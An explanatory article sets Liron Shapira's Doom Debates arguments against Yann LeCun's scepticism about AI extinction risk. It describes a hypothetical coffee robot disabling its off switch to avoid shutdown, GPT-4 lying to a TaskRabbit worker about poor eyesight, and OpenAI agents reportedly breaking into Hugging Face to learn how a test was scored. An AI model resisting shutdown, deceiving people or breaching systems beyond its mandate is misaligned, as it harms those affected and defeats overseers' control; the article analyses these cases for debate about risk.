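# Doom Debates' answers to Yann LeCun on AI risk

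## What are the Doom Debates episodes about Yann LeCun?

Doom Debates is a podcast about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Its host, Liron Shapira, puts the chance at about 50%. In many episodes he argues with a guest. In others, which he often labels "Liron Reacts", he plays or reads out someone's public statements and responds without that person taking part. Shapira has responded this way to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers the fear of extinction overblown. The only confirmed example is a segment of under seven minutes in a November 2024 episode.

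The two men disagree about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control over its future. People who discuss it often state their "P(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe.

### The two men

Shapira is an entrepreneur and angel investor. When the podcaster Theo Jaffee interviewed him in December 2023, he was running a counselling startup, Relationship Hero. Jaffee introduced him as one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety and a member of the rationalist movement, a community that grew up around the forum LessWrong and has long worried about advanced AI. Shapira has since posted the interview as *Who Was Liron Shapira Before Doom*. The earliest episode in Play Podcasts' listing of *Doom Debates!* dates from 10 June 2024. Shapira says the podcast's mission is to raise awareness of "imminent extinction" and build a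 culture of good debate, and he doesn't present himself as a neutral moderator. He belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that lobbies governments to halt development of more powerful systems.

Liron Shapira's P(doom) has hardly moved from 50%. Jaffee asked him in 2023 how he lived with that figure. He gave it again in July 2024, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson, and in November 2025, in an interview that he republished as Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*. That puts him somewhere in the middle of the range on his own show, where Hanson's figure is below 1% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.999%.

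LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In May 2026 he set out his current views in Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun thinks they are useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and he wants to replace them with a design of his own.

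LeCun has scientific credentials that Shapira lacks, but they don't settle the question of AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both take the danger seriously. In 2024 they supported SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, while Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, opposed it. Shapira devoted an episode to the bill that August.

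### How a reaction episode works

Shapira began making reaction episodes in the podcast's second week. On 21 June 2024 he released a 28-minute reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he said he was debating "in my head", and asked listeners whether they liked the idea. Later reaction episodes were much longer. Shapira typically goes point by point through an interview or talk that the other person gave elsewhere and tries to find the crux, the belief that the whole disagreement depends on.

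This lets Shapira answer people who would never come on a small podcast, and listeners hear his opponents' views in their own words. It also gives him time to think. After the live debate with Hanson, he recorded a separate analysis, explaining that he now had better counterarguments than he had given in the debate.

In this format, nobody can correct Shapira if he misreads a claim or picks a weak version of it. The format also rules out "double crux", which he calls his core technique in debate. In double crux, two people search together for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be false. One person alone can only guess what would change the other's mind.

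Keith Duggar's case suggests how much that matters. Duggar co-hosts the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. In September 2024 Shapira spent two hours disagreeing with what Duggar and his co-host, Tim Scarfe, had said in a recording about whether OpenAI's model o1 could reason. Three weeks later Duggar came on the show to defend himself. Shapira conceded a point nineteen minutes in, and he advertised the episode by saying that Duggar, surprisingly, had a high P(doom). The two agreed more about the danger of AI than their dispute over o1 suggested, which Shapira might not have learned from the recording alone.

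A live debate probably wouldn't have changed LeCun's mind. Shapira appeared on the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, in a conversation he posted as *Rationalist Podcasts Unite: The Bayesian*, and part of it was about why his guests, with one exception, never change their minds. But without LeCun on the show, listeners couldn't hear whether he would accept Shapira's account of his view.

Shapira has a partial remedy for this. Before meeting Hanson, he spent an hour and a half arguing Hanson's side against David Xu, a fellow believer in doom, because he thinks arguing against a position is productive only if you understand it. Rationalists call this exercise an ideological Turing test. There is no sign that he has done one for LeCun's position.

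### The November 2024 segment

In September 2024 Shapira started a variant of the reaction episode that covered quarrels about AI risk he saw on Twitter instead of one long interview. He called the first "Doom Tiffs #1". The second, "AI Twitter Beefs #2", came out on 13 November 2024 and runs for about 67 minutes. According to the episode notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, it covers eight disputes, the fifth of which is titled "Yann LeCun vs. Eliezer Yudkowsky". That segment runs from 30:26 to 37:13, about a tenth of the episode.

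Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher whose essays on LessWrong shaped much of the case for AI doom, and Shapira describes his own position as close to Yudkowsky's. In this segment, Shapira is commenting on Yudkowsky's argument with LeCun, whereas he names himself as one of the parties in two other segments of the same episode, on Samuel Hammond and David Deutsch. Yudkowsky's points against LeCun therefore count as Shapira's answers only if Shapira adopted them.

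The subject of the argument is harder to establish. Shapira's notes link to the two men's Twitter accounts but not to any particular post, and they don't summarize the exchange. They show when he discussed LeCun and for how long, but not which of LeCun's claims he was answering or how he argued against it.

LeCun and Yudkowsky had argued on Twitter before the November 2024 segment. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, on LessWrong, records one such exchange along with readers' reactions. In it, LeCun dismisses a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap to superintelligence, as "utterly impossible". But nothing connects that exchange to the segment, and they could have been arguing about something else by then.

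Doom Debates' *Sitemap* lists 54 posts for 2024, and "AI Twitter Beefs #2" is the only one whose title names LeCun. No episode title from mid-April 2025 to early June 2026 names him. These titles leave out the first months of 2025 and everything since early June 2026, so there may be another episode or two. LeCun may also come up in passing in episodes whose titles don't mention him.

There is no public sign that Shapira invited LeCun onto the show or that LeCun replied to the segment. LeCun has debated AI risk in public, however. At the Munk Debate in June 2023, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat.

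Shapira has given far more time to other people whose claims resemble LeCun's. The following reaction episodes all date from 2024.

| Person answered | Date | Length | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | 21 June | 28 min | Worries about AI doom are overblown |
| Martin Casado, technology investor | 31 July | 2 h 37 min | AI is only statistical models and simulation, so progress will be incremental |
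| Arvind Narayanan, computer scientist | 29 August and 13 October | 1 h 9 min and 1 h 13 min | AI is a normal technology, like the internet |
| Subbarao Kambhampati, computer scientist | 28 November | 3 h | LLMs can produce creative ideas but cannot truly reason |

Together these come to about eight and a half hours, compared with less than seven minutes for LeCun. They are a fair guide to how Shapira argues, but his arguments apply to LeCun only where LeCun makes the same claim for the same reason. Kambhampati's views on language models are the closest to LeCun's, but LeCun also proposes a different kind of system and argues that it would be safe. A defence of LLMs doesn't address that proposal.

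### Shapira's case in 2026

Shapira gave a compact version of his whole argument on 6 June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. He stated three claims and defended each against members of the audience, who came up one at a time while the rest voted on when to bring in the next challenger. LeCun was not the target. In the version he posted, Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, argued that AI will probably drive humanity extinct because:

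1. Godlike superintelligence is coming soon.
2. We won't align the first superintelligences.
3. Even with aligned superintelligence, the equilibrium is lethal.

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Shapira pointed his audience to *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress, for the timing. He expects such systems because of how he defines intelligence. In the 2024 episode on Casado, he described it as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in an enormous space of possibilities. Winning chess moves, working drugs and successful business plans are all such targets. Because this definition concerns results, it doesn't matter to Shapira whether a system achieves them by statistics or by something more like human thought. This puts him at odds with critics like Casado, who start from what the system is made of.

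Aligning an AI means making it pursue what its makers or users intend. When Shapira responded to the fitness writer Mike Israetel in July 2024, he thought it more likely than not that alignment would prove intractable within 5 to 20 years. One reason he gave that month, in a debate with the engineer Tilek Mamutov, was "edge instantiation", the idea that a powerful optimiser delivers exactly what its objective measures, without the other good things people assumed would come with it. For instance, a hospital AI whose only objective is to shorten the waiting list could do so by turning patients away. A related idea that recurs in his debates is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead an agent to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. If that is right, an AI can become dangerous without hating anyone, as long as it has a goal that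 people might interfere with.

Shapira also treats doom as the default. Introducing his August 2024 debate with the social scientist David Pinsof, he said anyone who understands basic things about intelligence should expect doom. Pinsof saw the same argument as a series of questionable assumptions. Much of the disagreement over P(doom) comes from this choice of starting point, because someone who starts from "probably fine" can accept many of Shapira's points and still arrive at a low estimate.

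The third claim, about equilibrium, is the least familiar. An equilibrium is a state that no party can improve for itself by changing course alone. Even if engineers solved alignment and every superintelligence faithfully served its owner, there would still be many owners competing with each other. Shapira linked this claim to Hanson's idea that people today live in a "dream time", an unusual era of slack before resources tighten. The worry would then be that systems that spend resources on keeping humans comfortable lose out to systems that don't. Shapira had already rejected one way out in the podcast's first episode, when his guest, Kelvin Santos, hoped that AIs would keep respecting property rights, so that people could live off their share of the capital. Shapira called such scenarios wishful thinking.

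Obedient machines don't by themselves make the world safe if the people giving the orders are rivals. Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because they do what their owners order but are still dangerous. In October 2024, Shapira spent half an hour disputing the investor Ben Horowitz's view that it is good for more countries to have them. His objections included escalation, rogue actors and accidents.

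The three claims don't form a simple chain in which breaking any link frees humanity. The second and third are alternative routes to the same end. Write *s* for the probability that superintelligence comes soon, *u* for the probability that the first systems are unaligned and that this proves fatal, and *e* for the probability that competition kills us if they are aligned. Then

P(doom) = *s* × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × *e*].

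If *s* = 0.8, *u* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.25, the total is Shapira's 50%, though these values are only an illustration and not his own. If someone then proved that alignment will succeed, *u* would fall to zero and the total would drop to 20%, which is still frightening. Lowering *s* works better on paper because it scales down everything else, but a later arrival may only move the danger beyond the period that the estimate covers.

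LeCun's argument against language models bears on *s*, and his proposal for AI that is safe by design bears on *u*. Neither would change *e* much, since it depends on how the owners of well-behaved machines treat one another.

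## Is the fear of extinction overblown?

LeCun has given at least five reasons for thinking the fear of extinction is overblown. Shapira calls the chain of reasoning that ends in extinction the "doom train", and he collects the "stops" where people reject it, several of which LeCun has used. Any one good reason would be enough for LeCun, so Shapira has to answer all five. The notes to the November 2024 segment don't record what Shapira argued, so his answers have to come from general episodes, where he was talking to or about other people.

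### The danger is too remote to study

In May 2024 Jan Leike, a safety researcher who was leaving OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that they should first have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. That October he told the Wall Street Journal that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes both remarks and gives his reason for picking cats. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and LeCun saw none of these in leading AI systems.

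The remark combines two claims. The first, that human-level AI is far off, depends on the technical limits of language models. The second is that nobody can usefully study a machine's safety before someone has a design for it. LeCun has said he expects alignment to be manageable, but that this too is speculation until such a design exists.

Shapira answered the second claim in a general interview that Doom Debates republished in November 2025. His example was the James Webb Space Telescope, which had to reach a difficult orbit, unfold itself and work on the first try. Engineers could test it on Earth but not in space, so they had to reason their way to confidence that it would work. In the same way, he said, "we know enough to be extremely worried" about superintelligence without having one to examine.

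The telescope example only partly supports his argument, because the telescope's engineers had a detailed design, which is what LeCun says is missing. It does show that people can reason about a machine they've never seen running, which is enough to justify worry, though not to solve the problem.

LeCun has said it's too early to say how dangerous AI is, but in June 2023 he put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with the risk of an asteroid wiping us out. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking orbits, and nobody has comparable data for AI. If it's too early to study the danger, it's also too early to call it that small. The same lack of data is a reason to be wary of Shapira's 50% estimate. He calls himself a Bayesian, meaning he's willing to put probabilities on one-off events as prediction markets do, but that doesn't make this number reliable.

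### Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate

While he was at Meta, LeCun wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI became smarter than them. He thought people who fear extinction confuse intelligence with dominance. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported the post, in which he pointed out that the smartest people don't rule the rest of us, and that many brilliant employees work for less brilliant bosses without wanting to replace them.

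LeCun argues that the desire to dominate comes from evolution. Chimpanzees and baboons live in hierarchies and compete for rank, while orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, do not. An AI did not evolve this way, so in his view it would want power only if an engineer gave it that drive.

Shapira's general answer is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require any such drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave LeCun a simple version of the argument in an online exchange in 2019. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off.

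Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose there's a 1% chance each minute that someone switches the robot off. On an errand of *n* minutes, it succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ. Suppose it can also disable its off switch before leaving, at a cost of 5% of the value of the coffee. Disabling the switch is then the better plan whenever

1 − 0.99ⁿ > 0.05,

which is true for errands of six minutes or more. On a 100-minute errand, a robot that leaves its switch alone delivers the coffee only 37% of the time.

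This calculation doesn't involve power, fear or dislike of humans, so LeCun could be entirely right about orangutans without refuting the argument. The robot values its own survival only as a way to get the coffee delivered. The off switch would still be an obstacle if the goal were a cure for cancer or a larger market share. Money, computing power and access to other people's machines are also useful for almost any goal, so the argument predicts that agents will seek them.

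Shapira used a business assistant as an example of the same reasoning in a general conversation with the journalist Robert Wright. They also discussed a test of GPT-4 before its release, in which the model, with help from its testers, got a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. It lied to complete its task, which didn't require any desire to deceive people.

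LeCun replied to Russell that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very stupid engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This reply more or less accepts Russell's logic. It moves the disagreement from what goals machines will develop to what engineers will build, and so to the guardrails in LeCun's own design.

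The argument requires an agent that plans far enough ahead and understands that it can't reach its goal if it is switched off. In the coffee example, a robot that plans only five minutes ahead leaves its off switch alone. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little to gain from avoiding shutdown, unlike an agent that runs a company for a year.

By LeCun's own account, human-level AI would have this ability. In a Le Point debate with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he defined intelligence as perceiving a situation, planning a response and acting to achieve a goal. Shapira has a similar idea that he calls "goal-completeness". A general AI could pursue any goal that someone gave it, just as a general-purpose computer can run any program.

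Even so, an AI with a motive from instrumental convergence would still need the means to act on it. A listener named Danny made this point in June 2024, in a question that Shapira answered on the show. Danny wrote that a great football coach knows exactly which actions would win the game but would still lose with a team of chimpanzees. An AI without a robot army would likewise depend on people to carry out its plans. This is a better version of LeCun's point about clever employees because it doesn't depend on what the AI wants. But it gets weaker as people connect AI agents to more computers, where the agents can act without help.

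### A sudden takeoff is impossible

LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter in April 2023 about whether the fear of extinction is overblown. LeCun said that warnings like Yudkowsky's were doing harm by frightening teenagers. He also argued that society already knows how to control superhuman entities, because corporations are entities of that kind and the law governs them.

Yudkowsky denied that corporations are superhuman in the relevant way. People "scale very poorly", he wrote, and it wasn't clear that all of Meta's employees together outdid the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension of brilliance. As for teenagers, he reminded LeCun that Facebook had contributed to a lot of teenage depression.

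Yudkowsky made the stronger argument about corporations. Corporations are powerful mostly because they can do many things at once, and they all depend on human staff who can object, resign or talk to the police. Even so, the law has sometimes been very slow to control them. The East India Company raised its own army and ruled much of India before the British government took over. Shapira has also discussed corporations as a form of superintelligence, in a general episode with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi.

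LeCun had a stronger case when he dismissed a "hard takeoff", though "utterly impossible" was too strong. He explained his reasons more fully in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. He expects progress to be gradual, with systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot arriving first and engineers correcting problems along the way. He doesn't expect anyone to discover a secret, switch on a machine and find that it's superintelligent.

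Shapira has largely given up the sudden version. According to the July 2024 notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, he pointed one guest, Tilek Mamutov, to a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which humanity gradually loses control. Shapira's 2026 livestream included a segment on why the "foom", slang for a runaway takeoff, is taking years and not hours. So he and LeCun no longer differ much over whether progress will be gradual. The important question is whether people would use the extra time to stop.

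### People won't build or deploy what is dangerous

LeCun has long assumed that people would make advanced AI safe before deploying it. In a post from the mid-2010s that Muehlhauser answered on his blog, he wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that you can't turn off. In the spring of 2023 he wrote that the worst that could happen was that nobody would work out how to make advanced AI safe, so nobody would deploy it.

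That is the worst case only if developers notice the danger before they deploy the system and all of them hold back. The danger is hard to notice if a system behaves well in tests and badly outside them, and it is hard for every developer to hold back when a company that waits loses business to one that doesn't.

Shapira attacked the second condition in a general episode in December 2024, reacting to an interview with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent two years working on safety at OpenAI. Shapira concluded that AI companies were "laughably clueless" about safety and were pushing ahead instead of slowing down. Four months earlier, he had called any plan reckless that didn't at least prepare for a pause after a "warning shot" that frightened enough people.

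LeCun and Shapira agree here more than they seem to. Both think people should stop building advanced AI if they can't make it safe. LeCun expects companies to stop on their own, whereas Shapira wants governments to make them.

### Good AI will check bad AI

In his 2019 exchange with Russell, LeCun argued that a machine built only to neutralise a rogue AI would beat it if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He told the Munk audience in 2023 that the good guys would have superior AI, and told Fridman in 2024 that well-behaved systems could police rogue ones.

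This works for spam filters, but not against every kind of attack. Someone who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, and the defenders then need months to make and distribute a vaccine, however clever their software is. Shapira discussed the general balance between attack and defence in 2024 episodes on Bret Weinstein and Arvind Narayanan. His broader answer is the third claim in his 2026 case, that even aligned superintelligences would end up in a lethal equilibrium.

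The argument also assumes what it's meant to show. Good AI can police bad AI only if someone first knows how to make a very capable AI good. If alignment is as hard as Shapira thinks, the AI doing the policing will be misaligned too.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun used most of these arguments on 22 June 2023, when he and Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the event sold out Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall.

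Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time, while LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and said people would keep it docile. His case therefore depended much more on people being careful than hers did.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience thought AI was an existential threat and 33% didn't. An unusual 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Afterwards the voting system broke down and the organisers collected votes by email. Accounts of the result differ:

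| Account | Shift towards LeCun and Mitchell |
| --- | --- |
| Final vote of 61% to 39%, as viewers of the recording reported it | 6 points |
| Global Nerdy | 4 points |
| The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) | 3 points |

In all three, the sceptics gained but a clear majority stayed worried. A gain this small doesn't show that the sceptics argued better. If the same fraction *x* of each camp changes sides, the worried share falls from 67% to (67 − 34*x*)%, because the larger camp has more people to lose. A 3-point drop needs only about 9% of each side to switch, and a 6-point drop about 18%. The people who answered the email may also have differed from those who voted in the hall.

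A better survey would follow the same people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares was not neutral, since he co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither audience's opinions are evidence of who is right about AI.

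### What LeCun said in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in May that LeCun considers forecasts of mass unemployment from AI wrong and "extremely destructive". The article partly supports him with figures showing that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026. But extinction is a separate forecast, which could be right even if the one about unemployment is wrong. His complaint that the forecasts are destructive, like his earlier one about teenagers, is about the effects of a belief, not whether it is true.

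LeCun and Hinton had long been allies before they quarreled publicly. VentureBeat covered the dispute, in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng sided with LeCun. LeCun thinks Hinton expects too much of language models. In the May 2026 interview with Unsupervised Learning, he argued that these models can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. If he's right, Hinton's alarm at their progress is premature.

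Yet LeCun called language models "intrinsically unsafe" in the same interview, and BestHub's *LeCun Slams Hinton’s LLM Enthusiasm and Defends World‑Model Research* summarises his view that they can easily escape constraints. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that people won't deploy dangerous AI, because companies have deployed language models widely. He could reply that they're unsafe in the way a badly made tool is, and too limited to threaten humanity, but that would mean we're safe because the models are weak rather than because their makers are cautious.

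### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

This looks like the kind of warning Shapira expects. The agents broke into a real company's computers as a step towards a mundane aim. As in the coffee robot example, nobody had to give them a drive to dominate.

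LeCun's supporters can read the same events as confirmation that language models make poor agents. If such systems escape constraints easily, developers should stop building agents this way, but one design's failure doesn't show that all others would fail. The damage was also far from catastrophic, and people found out in time to investigate, which broadly fits LeCun's view that problems will be corrected gradually.

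Both readings fit the facts, but the incident weakens LeCun's case more than Shapira's. It counts against the idea that AI without a wish to dominate will leave other people's property alone, and it shows a leading company losing control of agents it had chosen to run. It doesn't show that such agents could kill everyone, so it is much weaker evidence on whether Shapira's 50% is right. Instrumental convergence depends on whether a system pursues goals, not how it predicts text, so a new design would have to deal with the same problem.

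## Are language models far from human-level intelligence?

LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much companies scale them up. In December 2025, he said of the plan to reach superintelligence this way, "It's just never going to work," according to the notes to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). At Davos the next month, he called the AI industry "completely LLM-pilled", Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). In April, he told an audience that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it was counting on LLMs reaching human level, and he called this "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

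Whether LLMs are enough for human-level AI is a separate question from how soon any method will get there. The results of 2026 count against several of LeCun's arguments that LLMs are not enough, though his point about the physical world has held up better. His own forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive aren't very reassuring.

### Compounding errors

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. LeCun described this process in 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and compared it to answering a question without planning your words because your mind is on something else.

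His best-known mathematical objection is that small mistakes pile up. Suppose each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the text out of the set of correct answers. (This *e* stands for error and has nothing to do with the *e* in the formula for P(doom).) An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of writing 100 tokens without an error is about 37%, and the chance of writing 1,000 is about 0.004%. A page of text has several hundred tokens, so such a model could hardly ever write two good pages.

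| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even if the formula is right, it doesn't set a fixed limit. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model write ten times as much with the same reliability.

The formula also depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that errors are independent of each other. But mistakes tend to cluster, because a model that has misunderstood a question gets most of the answer wrong. A model that misreads one question in ten but answers the rest correctly is right 90% of the time, whether its answers are 100 tokens long or 10,000.

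The second assumption is that the model never recovers. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong has a chance *r* of getting back on track at each token. In the long run it is on track with probability

*r* / (*r* + *e*).

If *e* is 1% and *r* is 5%, that's 83%, and it stays there however long the answer gets. The exponential decline is gone, even though the model makes new mistakes just as often.

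Models can recover from mistakes in several ways. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, "reasoning" models have written out long working before they answer, and they can correct mistakes in it as they go. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. Reasoning models can also use far more tokens on a hard problem than on an easy one, which weakens a related complaint from LeCun's time at Meta. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises him as saying that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation for every response and can't think at length about hard problems.

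However, an agent can't undo some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email to the wrong person. LeCun's argument is still persuasive in these cases. At Brown, he warned that it might be dangerous for agents to act without being able to predict the consequences.

### Text and the senses

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information about the world. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he estimated that an LLM trains on about 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Someone reading for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

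16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

That is about 50 times as much as the LLM. LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it, and that nobody can build a good model of the world by predicting words alone.

Fridman rightly objected that language is already highly compressed. Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 gigabytes, as much data as 72,000 long novels. Children born blind are also a problem for the comparison, because they receive none of this visual data and still grow up to reason, plan and talk like anyone else. LeCun could reasonably answer that they learn about the world through touch and hearing, but then the 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes can't explain the difference between humans and language models.

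More basically, LeCun claims that intelligence needs "grounding", some contact with a reality outside language, though he allows that a simulation might be enough. Shapira seems to disagree. He discussed grounding in his second episode on Narayanan, in October 2024, and the notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* recommend Robert Wright's "excellent post" *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*.

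The physicist Adam Brown publicly debated the same issue with LeCun, and The Decoder covered the debate. Brown argued that scaling up current models can keep making them more capable, while LeCun replied that predicting tokens can't capture the physical world.

If LeCun is right about grounding, other methods could fix the shortage he has identified. By a common estimate, people upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so about half an hour of uploads contains as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. Learning from the video is harder than collecting it. LeCun told Fridman that his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to get systems to predict video, and he described much of that work as a failure.

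### The missing abilities

LeCun considers four abilities essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He credits cats with all four, and said in 2024 that LLMs have none of them or have them only "in a very primitive way".

Memory is still a weakness. A model doesn't normally learn from a conversation the way a new employee learns from a week at work, although an agent can keep notes in files and read them later. At Davos, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named several of the same gaps as LeCun, even though his company builds LLMs. According to Kahn, he wanted better long-term memory, continuous learning, learning from a few examples, and improved reasoning and planning. He also called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AI.

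LeCun told the Davos audience he couldn't imagine agents working unless they could predict the consequences of their actions. Either today's useful agents can do this to some extent, or they need less of that ability than he thought.

### Shapira's answer

As in his reply to Casado, Shapira judges a system by how well it steers towards outcomes, whatever its design. He gave a fuller version of this argument in March 2026 on Robert Wright's Nonzero podcast, and reposted the interview as *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*. Neither episode answers LeCun by name, but the argument applies to his claim.

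Shapira told Wright that the hard part of getting anything done is knowing the next step. An intelligent system takes in its current situation and produces the action most likely to achieve its goal. He thought GPT-3 could already do a lot of this in conversation. A programmer only had to write software that carries out each step, reports the result to the model and prompts it for the next step to turn such a model into an agent.

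The first attempts were poor. Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in such a loop, would try to register a web address, hit an error and get stuck. Shapira says he expected that to change within a few years. By the time he spoke to Wright, he was managing about four coding agents as if they were senior engineers. He would type a sentence or two, get back a full-page plan, approve it and receive a 500-line change that looked right to him.

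This is a sensible way to judge a machine, because if an agent finishes the job, it doesn't much matter that it chose its words one at a time. But we can't use a definition to predict which jobs an agent will be able to finish, and one that manages a software project well may not be able to drive a car. Shapira and LeCun also agree more than they seem to, because choosing the action that will lead to an outcome requires some way of telling what each action would do, which is what LeCun means by a world model. They disagree about whether an LLM can learn one from its training.

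### Software and mathematics in 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). People still direct and review the work, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan and go off track after a few hundred tokens.

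Mathematics is a harder test of reasoning. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős, and Shapira explained the result on his livestream *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

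The compounding-error formula gives an absurd answer here. Suppose Claude made a mistake in only one line in a million and never corrected any. The chance of getting 17 million lines right would be

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁷'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000004,

or about 1 in 24 million. A proof this long is possible because Lean rejects a bad step and the author can then write a better one.

LeCun made his remarks at Davos and Brown before this proof came out. He could point out that few other subjects have a checker as strict as Lean, and that no program can certify a business strategy or a diplomatic plan line by line. Claude also had help from Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). And LeCun has long treated abstract problems as the easy part. Speaking to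 Fridman, he cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and calculus are easier for computers than the everyday skills people take for granted.

But that reply doesn't defend what he said about reasoning. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis can reason, at least in mathematics. He also can't easily say that such systems no longer count as LLMs because companies have added reinforcement learning (training by reward). In his Information Bottleneck interview, he included synthetic data, human coaching and "new tweaks on RL" in the approach he expected to fail. That forecast was about superintelligence, so the proof doesn't refute it, but does make it look much less reliable.

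### Robots and physical skill

LeCun's case is strongest on the physical world. He told Fridman that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one attempt. At Davos he said that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but we still have no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. At Brown he called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world.

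"Completely helpless" goes too far, since driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. But they work only in areas that their operators have chosen, and they needed vastly more practice than a teenager does. The mathematics results don't show that a machine can learn a new physical task as quickly as a teenager learns to drive. About half an hour of Shapira's 2024 episode on Casado covers self-driving cars and "heavy tails", the many rare situations that make driving hard to automate.

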